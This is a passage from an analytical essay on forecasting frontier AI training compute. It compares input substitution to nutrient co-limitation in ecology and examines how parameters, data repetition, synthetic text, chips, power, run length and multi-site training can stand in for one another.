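Real communities do change in this way. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Co-limitation of N and P is more prevalent in the Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau*, reviewed 107 publications on alpine grasslands. Added nitrogen increased the growth of grasses and sedges but reduced that of legumes, many of which can draw nitrogen from the air. The gain in total aboveground growth shrank as experiments went on, which they attribute to a worsening shortage of phosphorus.

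### Is co-limitation only an average?

All these results are consistent with only one nutrient limiting each organism at any given moment. If a lake lacks nitrogen in spring and phosphorus in summer, adding either nutrient will raise the year's total growth. The same happens if different species lack different nutrients, or if different patches do, as in the uneven fields of the crop trials.

Nutrient limitation can change quickly. *Serial nitrogen-phosphate co-limitation controls the primary productivity in the transitional waters*, a 2025 study from the South China Sea, describes a site where nitrate stayed low for more than a day and then rose significantly in one morning. In *Quantification of Carbon and Phosphorus Co-Limitation in Bacterioplankton* (2014), Dorado-García, Medina-Sánchez and colleagues gave carbon, phosphorus or both to bacteria in a Spanish reservoir and a mountain lake.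 The type of co-limitation shifted within three weeks, and they suspect that predators ate some of the additional bacteria.

Species in the same water can also have different limits. *A Review of the Effect of Trace Metals on Freshwater Cyanobacterial Growth* (Facey, Apte and Mitrovic, 2019) describes an experiment in Lake Tanganyika in which iron stimulated cyanobacteria but not diatoms or green algae. In *Controlling Cyanobacterial Blooms in Hypertrophic Lake Taihu, China*, phosphorus appeared to limit diatoms, but nitrogen and phosphorus appeared to co-limit them when the researchers left out the period after a storm.

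Co-limitation of this kind is an artefact for a biologist studying cells, but it is real for someone predicting the total, because adding either nutrient raises that total. A training run's output is also a total, summed over time. If a cluster is short of power on some days and short of working chips on others, more of either will increase the FLOP completed by the end, even though extra chips can't make up for missing power on any single day.

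### Where the comparison with a developer breaks down

A developer's budget corresponds to the plant's energy. Suppose a developer spends $12 billion, half on chips and half on power, and needs the two in fixed proportions. If the price of chips falls by two-thirds, it can spend $3 billion on chips and $9 billion on power and get a run 50% larger. As with the plant, the gain depends on the ability to shift spending.

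Plants adjust by rules that evolved over many generations of shortages. Developers can plan for a shortage before it arrives, but they can misjudge it, and they sign contracts that are hard to undo. They also can't adjust every input at the same speed. Grid connections take so long that a developer that discovers a power shortage a year before its run may not be able to fix it with more money. The developer's position is then closer to the first row of the plant's table than to the second.

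Competition further complicates the comparison. Plants compete with their neighbors for nutrients, and developers compete for chips, whose production takes years to expand. One developer can increase its largest run by outbidding the others, but if they all move money into the same scarce component, much of that money will only raise the price. Anyone estimating how much reallocation can help therefore has to specify whether one developer is reallocating or all of them are.

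Most of the field evidence comes from communities of species, which resemble the whole AI industry more than a single company. A forecast of the largest training run is about one developer, which is more like a single species. For single species, there is less evidence against the idea that only the scarcest nutrient limits growth.

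## How far parameters and compute can replace training data

Substitution between inputs is easier to test in language models than in crops or algae, because researchers can train hundreds of small models, vary parameters and tokens separately, and record each model's loss. The results matter for the data ceiling because a developer that reaches it can still use more compute by adding parameters.

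Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives a ceiling of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 500 trillion tokens of text, assuming a compute-optimal run with 25 trillion parameters. A model with 250 trillion parameters would use ten times as much compute on the same text. Researchers call such a model undertrained because it gets fewer tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. The extra compute improves the model less than it would with more text, and the forecaster needs to know how much less.

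### The Chinchilla formula as a production function

DeepMind's Chinchilla study described its results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can fully predict the next word from the earlier ones. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so with a fixed amount of text the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β.

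If the two exponents are equal, this is a CES function in disguise. Subtracting E and raising both sides to the power −1/α gives

(L − E)^(−1/α) = [A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−α)]^(−1/α)

The right-hand side is the CES function with ρ = −α, and therefore

σ = 1/(1 − ρ) = 1/(1 + α)

The left-hand side rises as the loss falls, so it can measure quality. Any other measure based only on the loss would give the same σ, because σ depends on which combinations of parameters and tokens produce equally good models. When the exponents α and β differ, σ varies, but at the compute-optimal ratio it equals 1/(1 + the average of α and β).

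### What a fixed-proportions law changes

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, make the same derivation. The Chinchilla exponents are 0.339 for parameters and 0.285 for tokens, and their average gives σ ≈ 0.76. Hao and Merrill then replace the formula with a simpler one:

quality = min(a·N^α, b·D^β)

Taking the smallest ceiling sets σ to 0. This is defended as a reasonable approximation because parameters and tokens must grow together to avoid diminishing returns. That is true of any σ below 1, but the estimate of 0.76 is much closer to 1 than to 0.

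The simplification matters most when text is scarce. Hao and Merrill model a monopolist that trains a model and sells access to it to maximize profit. Once the monopolist has used all the text, its best model has as many parameters as the text supports under the fixed-proportions law. Cheaper compute doesn't change that number, so the monopolist trains the same model for less money. Hao and Merrill conclude that if today's runs are short of data, spending on them is growing faster than profit would justify.

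Under the Chinchilla formula, a data-limited run grows as compute gets cheaper. Suppose every unit of loss removed is worth the same amount of money, and ignore the cost of running the model afterwards. The developer adds parameters until another one would cost more than the loss it removes is worth, which makes the best model size proportional to (FLOP per dollar)^σ. With σ = 0.74, halving the price of compute makes the run about 66% larger and lowers spending on it by 17%. If FLOP per dollar improves by 37% a year, as Hao and Merrill assume, the run would grow by about 26% a year on the same text. Spending still falls as compute gets cheaper, as they found, but the result that a data-limited run has a fixed size depends on setting σ to 0.

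The fixed-proportions law also does not explain why developers often overtrain models, meaning they use more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. Under this law, the extra tokens would not improve the model.

### What ten times the parameters can do

A 2024 replication of the Chinchilla study found exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. Using 0.36 for both simplifies the arithmetic and gives σ = 0.74. In a compute-optimal run with equal exponents, the model-size and text terms are equal. If each is set to 1, the avoidable loss is 2.

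Multiplying the parameters by ten reduces the first term to 10^(−0.36) = 0.44, which brings the avoidable loss to 1.44. A developer with plenty of text would increase parameters and tokens together, each by √c when compute rises by a factor of c. The avoidable loss would then be 2 × c^(−0.18), which equals 1.44 when c is about 6.3. A run with ten times the compute and no new text therefore reaches the same loss as a balanced run with about 6.3 times the compute.

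| Increase in parameters and compute, same text | Balanced run of equal quality |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 6.3 times |
| 100 times | 18 times |
| 1,000 times | 30 times |
| unlimited | 47 times |

The first doubling wastes almost nothing. Removing the model-size term completely halves the avoidable loss, and 2^(1/0.18) is about 47, which gives the last row.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* (2024) describes the same plateau. In a simple model with 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could provide at most the equivalent of about two orders of magnitude of balanced scaling. The original Chinchilla exponents give a factor of about 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, which matches that estimate after rounding.

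Epoch AI's scaling report suggests in a footnote that developers might undertrain by a factor of up to 3,000 before the loss gradient, the rate at which more compute lowers the loss, drops to a tenth of its value under Chinchilla scaling. Even if that is right, the total gain can be modest when the gradient declines this slowly. In the example, a 3,000-fold increase in parameters would match only a 35-fold balanced run.

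The formula also gives the extra compute needed when text is scarce. A developer with half the text of a balanced run needs about 26% more compute to match it. With a quarter of the text, the developer needs 4.5 times the balanced run's compute, and with less than about 15%, no number of parameters is enough.

Many developers could begin by giving up overtraining. *Will we run out of data* estimates that Meta's Llama 3 70B was overtrained tenfold, and that overtraining by up to 100 times might maximize profit. A developer whose last model was overtrained tenfold could make its next one ten times larger and train it on the same text, which would bring it to the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters. The extra compute would improve quality efficiently, but each answer would cost more to produce.

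### Counting FLOP or counting quality

If a forecaster is predicting training compute in FLOP, the production function is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This function is Cobb–Douglas, so the elasticity of substitution between parameters and data (σ) is 1, and enough parameters can make up for any shortage of text. If the forecaster is predicting model quality, σ is about 0.75, and adding parameters without more text improves quality only up to a plateau.

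Suppose a developer has enough power and chips for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP but only 500 trillion tokens. A forecaster who takes the smallest ceiling would report the data ceiling, 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But the developer could use all 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by making the model 2.7 times as large as the recommended ratio allows for that many tokens. With exponents of 0.36, the result would be as good as a balanced run of 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The usual method therefore understates the size of this run by 63% and its balanced equivalent by 59%.

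The effect on a full forecast is smaller, because data is often not the lowest ceiling. In the earlier example with four independent ceilings, the median of the smallest was 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Leaving out the data ceiling raises that median to 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the chance of reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP from 32% to 40%. The figures without the data ceiling are the right ones for a forecast in FLOP. A forecast in balanced equivalents must lie between the figures with and without it, because undertraining recovers some, but never all, of what is lost to a shortage of text.

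### Repeating the same text

Instead of enlarging the model, a developer can train it on the same text several times. Each complete pass is an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues produced the standard formula for this in 2023. It replaces D in the Chinchilla loss with an effective number of tokens:

effective tokens = U × [1 + r·(1 − e^(−R/r))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes and r is a constant from the fit. In this formula, the first repeats are worth nearly as much as new text. Later ones add less and less but never do harm, and the total approaches a limit of U × (1 + r).

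It can do harm, though, because a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting new text. This is overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured it by training hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were new. The actual loss was higher, and the gap grew faster than the number of repeats. It was also larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. The simplest version of their law adds one term to the Chinchilla loss:

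overfitting penalty = P × R × N/U

where P is a constant. In this term, the two ways of coping with a shortage of text get in each other's way, since a larger model makes every repeat more harmful. Past a certain amount of compute, the law favors a larger model with fewer epochs.

To check, Lovelace and colleagues trained the models that each law recommended for the same text and compute. They scored the models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the plain Chinchilla formula recommended 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, which gave a perplexity of 20.4. The 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, which gave 19.3. The new law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, which gave 17.7.

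A forecaster using C = 0.3D² would put the data ceiling for 500 million tokens at 7.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and these runs used about 270 times as much compute. The comparison shows that using a fixed amount of compute the wrong way can waste much of it.

### Stronger regularization

Developers can also reduce overfitting with regularization, which discourages memorization. A common form is weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues compared the standard strength with one ten times greater. The stronger setting reduced P by about 70%, though it raised the loss slightly when training used each token only once. The table shows their results for 250 million unique tokens, with the law fitted separately to each setting and used to choose the model size and number of epochs.

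| Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the data ceiling | Perplexity, standard weight decay | Perplexity, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 160 | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 270 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 530 | 23.1 | 20.3 |

Doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP made the model slightly worse with the standard setting, but with strong weight decay the model was still improving at 530 times the ceiling. How well compute can replace text therefore depends on the training method, so a forecaster who measured it with ordinary settings would find a limit that better settings can raise.

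More text still helped. With 10¹⁹ FLOP and 500 million unique tokens, models reached a perplexity of about 18.5, well below the 20.3 in the last row.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. With suitable regularization, loss fell steadily as models grew, so the researchers could extrapolate the curve to infinite size. The extrapolated loss was lower for an ensemble, a group of independently trained models whose predictions are combined. The best recipe also repeated the text, and the baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to match its extrapolated loss on 200 million tokens.

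If that ratio held at the frontier, 5.17 times as many effective tokens would raise the data ceiling about 27-fold, because the ceiling grows with the square of the number of tokens. But Llama 3.1 405B used more than 70,000 times as many tokens as the paper's 200 million. The paper's scaling laws imply that the gain would persist with more data, but that is a very long extrapolation. The gain also assumes infinite compute, and it overlaps with the gains from larger models and repetition, so multiplying them together would count some of the improvement twice.

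Running a large ensemble would be expensive, so the researchers trained a single model, one-eighth the size of the ensemble, to imitate it. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. This method would let a developer use extra compute during training without paying to run a huge model for every customer question.

Both studies used small models, and Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their exponents hold at the frontier. A commenter on the forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that repetition may help less there, because very large datasets may already explain the same ideas many times in different words, so further passes would add less than they do in small datasets. The commenter thinks this should be easy to test, but doubts that the 2023 experiments did so. On the other hand, the penalty in the small experiments came partly from models with more parameters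 than unique tokens. Frontier models have few parameters relative to their text, since a compute-optimal model has one for every 20 tokens.

### Generating new text

Developers can use compute to generate synthetic training data. The 2024 estimate that this would roughly double the compute needed for a model assumes that the new model uses ten times the training compute of the existing model that writes its text. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the new model then has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters. Epoch AI had found that letting a model write out its reasoning step by step makes its output as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute, but generating that output takes ten times as much compute.

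A model needs about two operations per parameter to generate one token. If the new model has N parameters, the model generating its training text has N/3.2, so each token of good text takes 10 × 2 × N/3.2 ≈ 6.3N operations to generate. This is about the same as the 6N operations needed to train the new model on that token.

A developer can compare this with the extra compute that undertraining requires. If it has half the text it needs, generating the rest adds about 50% to the compute, while enlarging the model adds only 26%. The two methods require about the same compute when the developer has 40% of the text. Below that, synthetic data requires less, if it works as well as human writing. Combining the methods would require less compute than using either alone, because slight undertraining adds almost none.

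A developer can generate synthetic text for months before the training run, using chips in many places. The compute for this therefore comes more from the developer's total supply than from what the final run can use at one time.

The main doubt is whether the generated text would be good enough. As of 2024, synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer. Essays are harder to judge, and if the checks are imperfect, more compute may stop improving the text. Models trained too heavily on other models' output can also get worse, a problem known as model collapse. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero as to train it, but the rules of Go determine who won, and most writing has no comparable rule for judging quality.

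### How far to trust the exponents

All these estimates depend on the form and constants of the loss formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla formula makes its largest errors when parameters and tokens are far out of balance, which is where someone studying undertraining needs it. The formula adds two separate terms, so it implies that extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text there is. Their measurements showed that increasing both together helps more than the formula allows. They corrected this with one more constant, k:

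L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, the new law is the Chinchilla formula. k came out between 0.31 and 0.45 on two sets of training runs, a public set of 404 and SK-Grid, a set of 134 that the researchers trained themselves. For SK-Grid's largest test runs, the new law cut the average error in predicted loss from 5.2% to 0.7%.

Videau and colleagues don't report σ, but it can be calculated from their exponents. Raising the bracket to the power k changes the loss but not which combinations of parameters and tokens are equally good, so the same formula for σ applies with the new α and β. The table compares these fits with others that Hao and Merrill list, including three model families from a 2026 study. The last two columns repeat the earlier comparison with a balanced run, allowing for unequal exponents.

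| Fit | α, β | σ | Ten times the parameters match | Unlimited parameters match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 0.34, 0.28 | 0.76 | 6.2 times | 50 times |
| Replication, 2024 | 0.35, 0.37 | 0.74 | 6.4 times | 55 times |
| 2026 study, first family | 0.25, 0.21 | 0.81 | 7.1 times | 210 times |
| 2026 study, second family | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.82 | 7.4 times | 390 times |
| 2026 study, third family | 0.18, 0.23 | 0.83 | 8.1 times | 3,500 times |
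| Public runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.27, 0.24 | 0.80 | 6.9 times | 150 times |
| Public runs, Skaling law | 0.32, 0.39 | 0.74 | 6.8 times | 93 times |
| SK-Grid, Chinchilla formula | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.75 | 6.3 times | 54 times |
| SK-Grid, Skaling law | 0.73, 0.63 | 0.60 | 4.1 times | 6.3 times |

The fits broadly agree that a tenfold increase in parameters matches a balanced run with 4 to 8 times the compute. That increase means about two tokens per parameter, a ratio within the range of the experiments. The fits disagree much more about the plateau, because it is an extrapolation to a model of infinite size. On SK-Grid, the same runs give a limit of 54 with one formula and 6.3 with the other. A forecaster can use the estimate for a tenfold increase with some confidence, but the 47-fold limit is little more than a guess.

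The Chinchilla formula does better on other data. On the original Chinchilla measurements and on a set of training runs on computer code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the two laws were about equally accurate. Lovelace and colleagues found that the formula's published constants, which had been fitted to runs with different text and training code, explained only 71% of the variation in 29 single-epoch runs by Muennighoff and colleagues. Refitting the constants while keeping the same formula raised this to 98.9%.

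This also resolved a disagreement about repeating training data. Muennighoff and colleagues had used the published constants and recommended smaller models and more epochs. With constants from their own runs, the data supported larger models and fewer epochs, as Lovelace and colleagues advise.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, are more critical, arguing that the formula often fits significantly worse than other methods and has no strong theoretical basis. They prefer to fit a separate curve for each amount of text, each with its own plateau, or to let a small neural network learn the whole pattern. These methods suit questions about runs similar to those already measured. A forecast for 2030 has to go well beyond those runs, where a flexible method has little data to guide it.

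### Sparse models and the ratio itself

The data ceiling also depends on the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters, which is higher for sparse models. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a January 2025 paper that compared sparse and ordinary models directly. To be compute-optimal, a model that uses one parameter in eight needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. One that uses one in 32 needs about six times as many.

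The essay starts from 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta found best for its own data when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. From this it derives a ratio of 240 for the sparser design. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens support only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a twelfth of the usual ceiling. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, which the essay suggests might come from repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, though probably with poor results. The developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout reported training on 36 and 40 trillion tokens, respectively.

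A sparse model reaches a given quality with less compute, so the lower ceiling in FLOP doesn't mean an equally large loss of quality. Developers can also choose how sparse to make a model. A developer with plenty of chips and too little text could use more of the model's parameters on each token, using some of the compute that sparsity saves to get more out of the text.

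## How far time, chips, power and location can replace one another

Extra compute can make up for some missing text, but the compute itself comes from physical inputs. These combine by multiplication:

compute = run length × utilization × number of chips × peak speed per chip

power = number of chips × watts per chip

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. By the first line alone, a developer could halve any factor and double another without losing compute, so σ would be 1 for every pair. But changing one factor often changes the others, or has drawbacks that a count of FLOP leaves out.

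Epoch AI used this arithmetic in 2024 to estimate how much power the trend in training compute would require. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times as large as Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch expected better chips (4-fold), 8-bit numbers (2-fold) and longer runs (3-fold) to cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or 6 GW. If it lasted only 72 days, as Meta's did, it would need about 17 GW.

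### Chips and power, before and after construction

A finished data center needs chips and power in a nearly fixed ratio, so adding only one of them doesn't increase its computing capacity.

Developers can trade time or money for power when they choose which chips to buy. The leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so a developer with a fixed grid connection can get about 40% more compute by waiting a year for better chips, or by paying more for the best ones now.

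Developers can also pay for more power. At 2024 prices, an H100 cost about $30,000. Building enough gas-fired capacity to run it would have cost $1,500 to $4,000, and Epoch AI put the electricity for a 270-day run at about $2,000. Power therefore added at most 20% to the cost of the chip. At those prices, a developer would much rather buy more power than buy extra chips to save power. The main obstacles are permits, grid connections and construction time.

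### Running chips below full power

If more power isn't available, the operator can run more chips and cap the power of each. In a simple textbook model, a circuit's power is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. Slower circuits can work at a lower voltage, so power falls roughly with the cube of speed. A chip at half power would then run at 79% of full speed.

The saving for the whole data center is much smaller because an H100 draws 700 watts itself but 1,700 watts including its share of the server, network and cooling. Halving the chip's power saves 350 watts, plus about a fifth more for cooling and power distribution, or 420 watts in all. If the rest of the server draws as much as before, the same supply can run 33% more chips, but because each runs slower, total compute rises by only 5%. Under these assumptions, no other power cap would do much better.

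This is far below the 40% gain in the earlier invented example, where the power for the whole server halved. If the rest of a real server's power draw fell in proportion to the chip's, the gain at half power would be 59%. A forecaster therefore needs a measurement of a complete server during training, because measuring the chip alone would overstate the gain. The cube rule is also only approximate, and capping power slows the chips less when they spend much of their time waiting for data.

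If the gain is only 5%, capping the chips' power is a last resort. It means buying a third more chips, which costs about $10,000 for each existing H100. Adding a few chips at full power, along with the electricity to run them, gives the same gain for roughly a fifth of that.

### Longer runs and the value of waiting

Time is the input that most easily replaces the others. On Epoch AI's figures for 2030, a 5 GW campus would need a little over 300 days for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 14 GW, so the extra 200 or so days replace about 9 GW of power.

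The price of a longer run is that the developer must start with older chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, modelled a developer who wants the most compute from a given budget by a fixed deadline. If progress is exponential at rate g, a run that starts L years before the deadline delivers compute in proportion to

L × e^(−gL)

If a training run must end by a fixed date, starting it earlier increases its length, L, but means using worse chips and methods. If chips and methods improve exponentially at a combined rate g, the product of the run's length and their quality is highest when L = 1/g, so the optimal run is shorter when progress is faster.

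| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The last two rows assume that the developer can't add chips during the run. If it can, it has less reason to wait for a bigger budget. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which all three improve and new chips join the run, and it gives 10.2 months.

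Epoch AI later updated the row for chips and methods, assuming that methods improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. The result was 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It depends most on how fast methods improve. Raising that rate alone from twofold to sixfold a year shortens the result from about 12 months to just under 6.

Run lengths near the optimum also give quite similar results. The table uses the updated rates to compare runs of different lengths with a 100-day run, all with the same finish date and budget.

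| Run length | FLOP | Compute adjusted for better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 days | 1.84 | 1.36 |
| 300 days | 2.55 | 1.39 |
| 400 days | 3.13 | 1.27 |

The second 100 days of a training run improve the model far less than the first, and the third add almost nothing. Total FLOP, however, keeps rising until the run lasts about 3.3 years. A nine-month limit on run length is therefore a judgement about model quality, like the compute-optimal ratio behind the data ceiling. A forecaster estimating the largest possible run in FLOP has no reason to impose that limit.

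Sevilla and colleagues argue that their model applies even though many developers have no fixed deadline, because many companies start runs at different times, and at any given date the largest new AI model will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. They also expect actual runs to be shorter than their estimates, because uncertainty about future progress makes a long commitment riskier and because hardware fails. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 servers, it couldn't go more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair.

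It is less clear whether developers will use this margin. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. But leading runs have reportedly settled at about two months, which suggests that developers prefer to stop much earlier. If run length stops growing, they could compensate with more chips and power, or let training compute grow more slowly. In its work with EPRI, Epoch AI treats that choice as the main reason power demand might exceed its historical trend.

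### When more chips mean lower utilization

Adding chips to shorten a run works well only up to a point. The chips share the work by splitting large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory, so arithmetic falls faster than data movement as the pieces shrink. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 needs matrices with at least about 900 rows and columns to stay fully busy, because with smaller ones it spends part of its time waiting for data.

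Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimated when this becomes a problem. Their program searches the ways of dividing a run among chips and picks the fastest. For three-month runs on H100s, utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Runs above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP are impossible at any utilization, because the delays between successive steps alone would take more than three months. (The paper's abstract rounds these limits to 10²⁸ and 10³¹.)

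Between the two limits, which are about three orders of magnitude apart, adding chips still speeds up training, but less than proportionally. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips when bandwidth is the bottleneck. At that rate, doubling the chips would make the run 59% to 68% faster, and halving the training time would take 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips. Once latency is the bottleneck, adding chips no longer speeds up training.

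Using faster chips can lower the training size at which efficiency starts to decline. The estimated threshold was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100's memory and network speeds had improved less than its arithmetic speed.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tested hypothetical improvements to the H100. In the baseline case, NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, links only the eight chips in a server.

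| Hardware | Size at which utilization falls below 80% (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speeds across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both changes | 5 × 10³¹ |

Lower latency raises the limit on training run size 5-fold and higher bandwidth raises it 20-fold, but both together raise it 2,500-fold. Because each helps on its own, this resembles the independent co-limitation that ecologists find in some lakes and grasslands. Estimating separate ceilings for bandwidth and latency would miss most of the combined gain.

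### Batch size, depth and the latency wall

The latency formula used for the 2024 ceilings has a simpler version if batch size and the number of layers grow at the same rate as models get larger. The wall is then proportional to

(batch size × run length / (layers × delay per step))²

Doubling the run length therefore quadruples both the wall and the size at which utilization starts to fall, which rises to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for six-month runs on H100s. Epoch AI's headline run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would still exceed that size unless hardware or methods improve, but the 2024 power calculation assumed normal utilization.

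A larger batch has the same effect as a longer run, but it uses more compute and text to reach the same quality. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from earlier work at OpenAI:

progress per batch = maximum progress / (1 + K/B)

where B is the batch size and K is the size at which a batch achieves half the maximum. If a developer doubles the batch from K to 2K, progress per batch rises from one-half of the maximum to two-thirds. The run then needs 25% fewer batches but 50% more tokens, and therefore 50% more compute. A developer who is also short of text would find this exchange especially expensive.

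The useful batch size appears to grow as models improve, and the forecast depends heavily on how fast. The baseline assumes that it grows with roughly the sixth root of training compute. Epoch AI reports that under a faster rule from a 2024 study, utilization would not start to fall until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek raises that threshold to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Measuring useful batch sizes in large models would therefore narrow the forecast much more than better figures for network delays would. Money may be the limit at these sizes anyway, since 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

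A developer could also build a wider model with fewer layers. Halving the layers quadruples the wall, but nobody knows how much worse this would make a frontier model. The estimate of how depth grows comes from the models in the Chinchilla study, which did not test whether their depth was the best choice. Depth may be flexible, since researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss of performance.

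Finally, a developer could use less text per parameter. The wall limits the number of batches multiplied by the number of layers, so making the model wider uses more FLOP without adding steps. Epoch AI considers this implausible because undertraining turns compute into capability less efficiently, but that seems too strict for small departures from the compute-optimal ratio. By the earlier calculation, doubling the parameters on the same text doubles the compute and matches a balanced run with 1.9 times the original compute, so almost all the extra compute is useful.

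### One campus or many

Spreading a run over several sites gives it access to more power but requires longer connections and complicates training. Joining nearby sites is simplest, but they draw on the same grid. Northern Virginia, the largest American hub, had about 5 GW of data center capacity in 2024, and Epoch AI expected about 10 GW by 2030. A 10 GW run would take all of that 2030 capacity, so the developer would have to look for sites outside the region.

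Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would need about 0.8 GW on average, less than the 1.2 GW planned for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. But Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they turn to this kind of training.

The cost of linking data centers is unlikely to prevent developers from spreading a training run across several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to link its data centers. That is about 5% of the $200 billion in hardware that Epoch AI estimated for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the fiber can also serve other purposes.

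Developers can also send less data between sites by combining their work less often than after every batch. With DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted loss curves to DiLoCo and ordinary training. The curves predicted that DiLoCo would often reach a lower loss on the same number of tokens, and further runs confirmed this while cutting communication more than 100-fold. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reached similar quality to ordinary training with 1/400 of the bandwidth. Its method sends only part of the model at a time, continues training during the transfer and compresses each number it sends to four bits.

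If DiLoCo cut communication 100-fold, the 2024 limit for a single switch between sites would rise from 3 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, above the top of the range for distributed power. But bandwidth was already unlikely to be the main limit by 2030, so DiLoCo would mostly save money on fiber and let developers use sites with poor connections, without increasing the total power available.

Training across several sites may also improve utilization. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), sites don't wait for one another, so a failure at one doesn't stop the rest. Under severe simulated failures, the system used 88% of its capacity for useful training, compared with 58% for a version of ordinary training that also adapts to failures. This is 52% more useful work from the same chips, though real clusters may fail less often. The method can also combine different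 generations of chips in one run, so a developer could add older chips wherever there is power for them.

The tests used much smaller models than a 2030 run would. Decoupled DiLoCo matched ordinary training at up to 9 billion parameters, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter run across four American regions on links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model in Epoch's bandwidth calculation had 16 trillion parameters, over a thousand times as many. Decoupled DiLoCo did better relative to ordinary training as models grew, which is encouraging. But *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most studies compare only prediction errors, and few have tested how well the models perform tasks after further training.

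Ordinary internet connections are far more restrictive. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending one 8-bit copy of a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about 25 days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at the frontier, but that its developers are unlikely to gather enough compute for that this decade.

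### What a developer can change within a year

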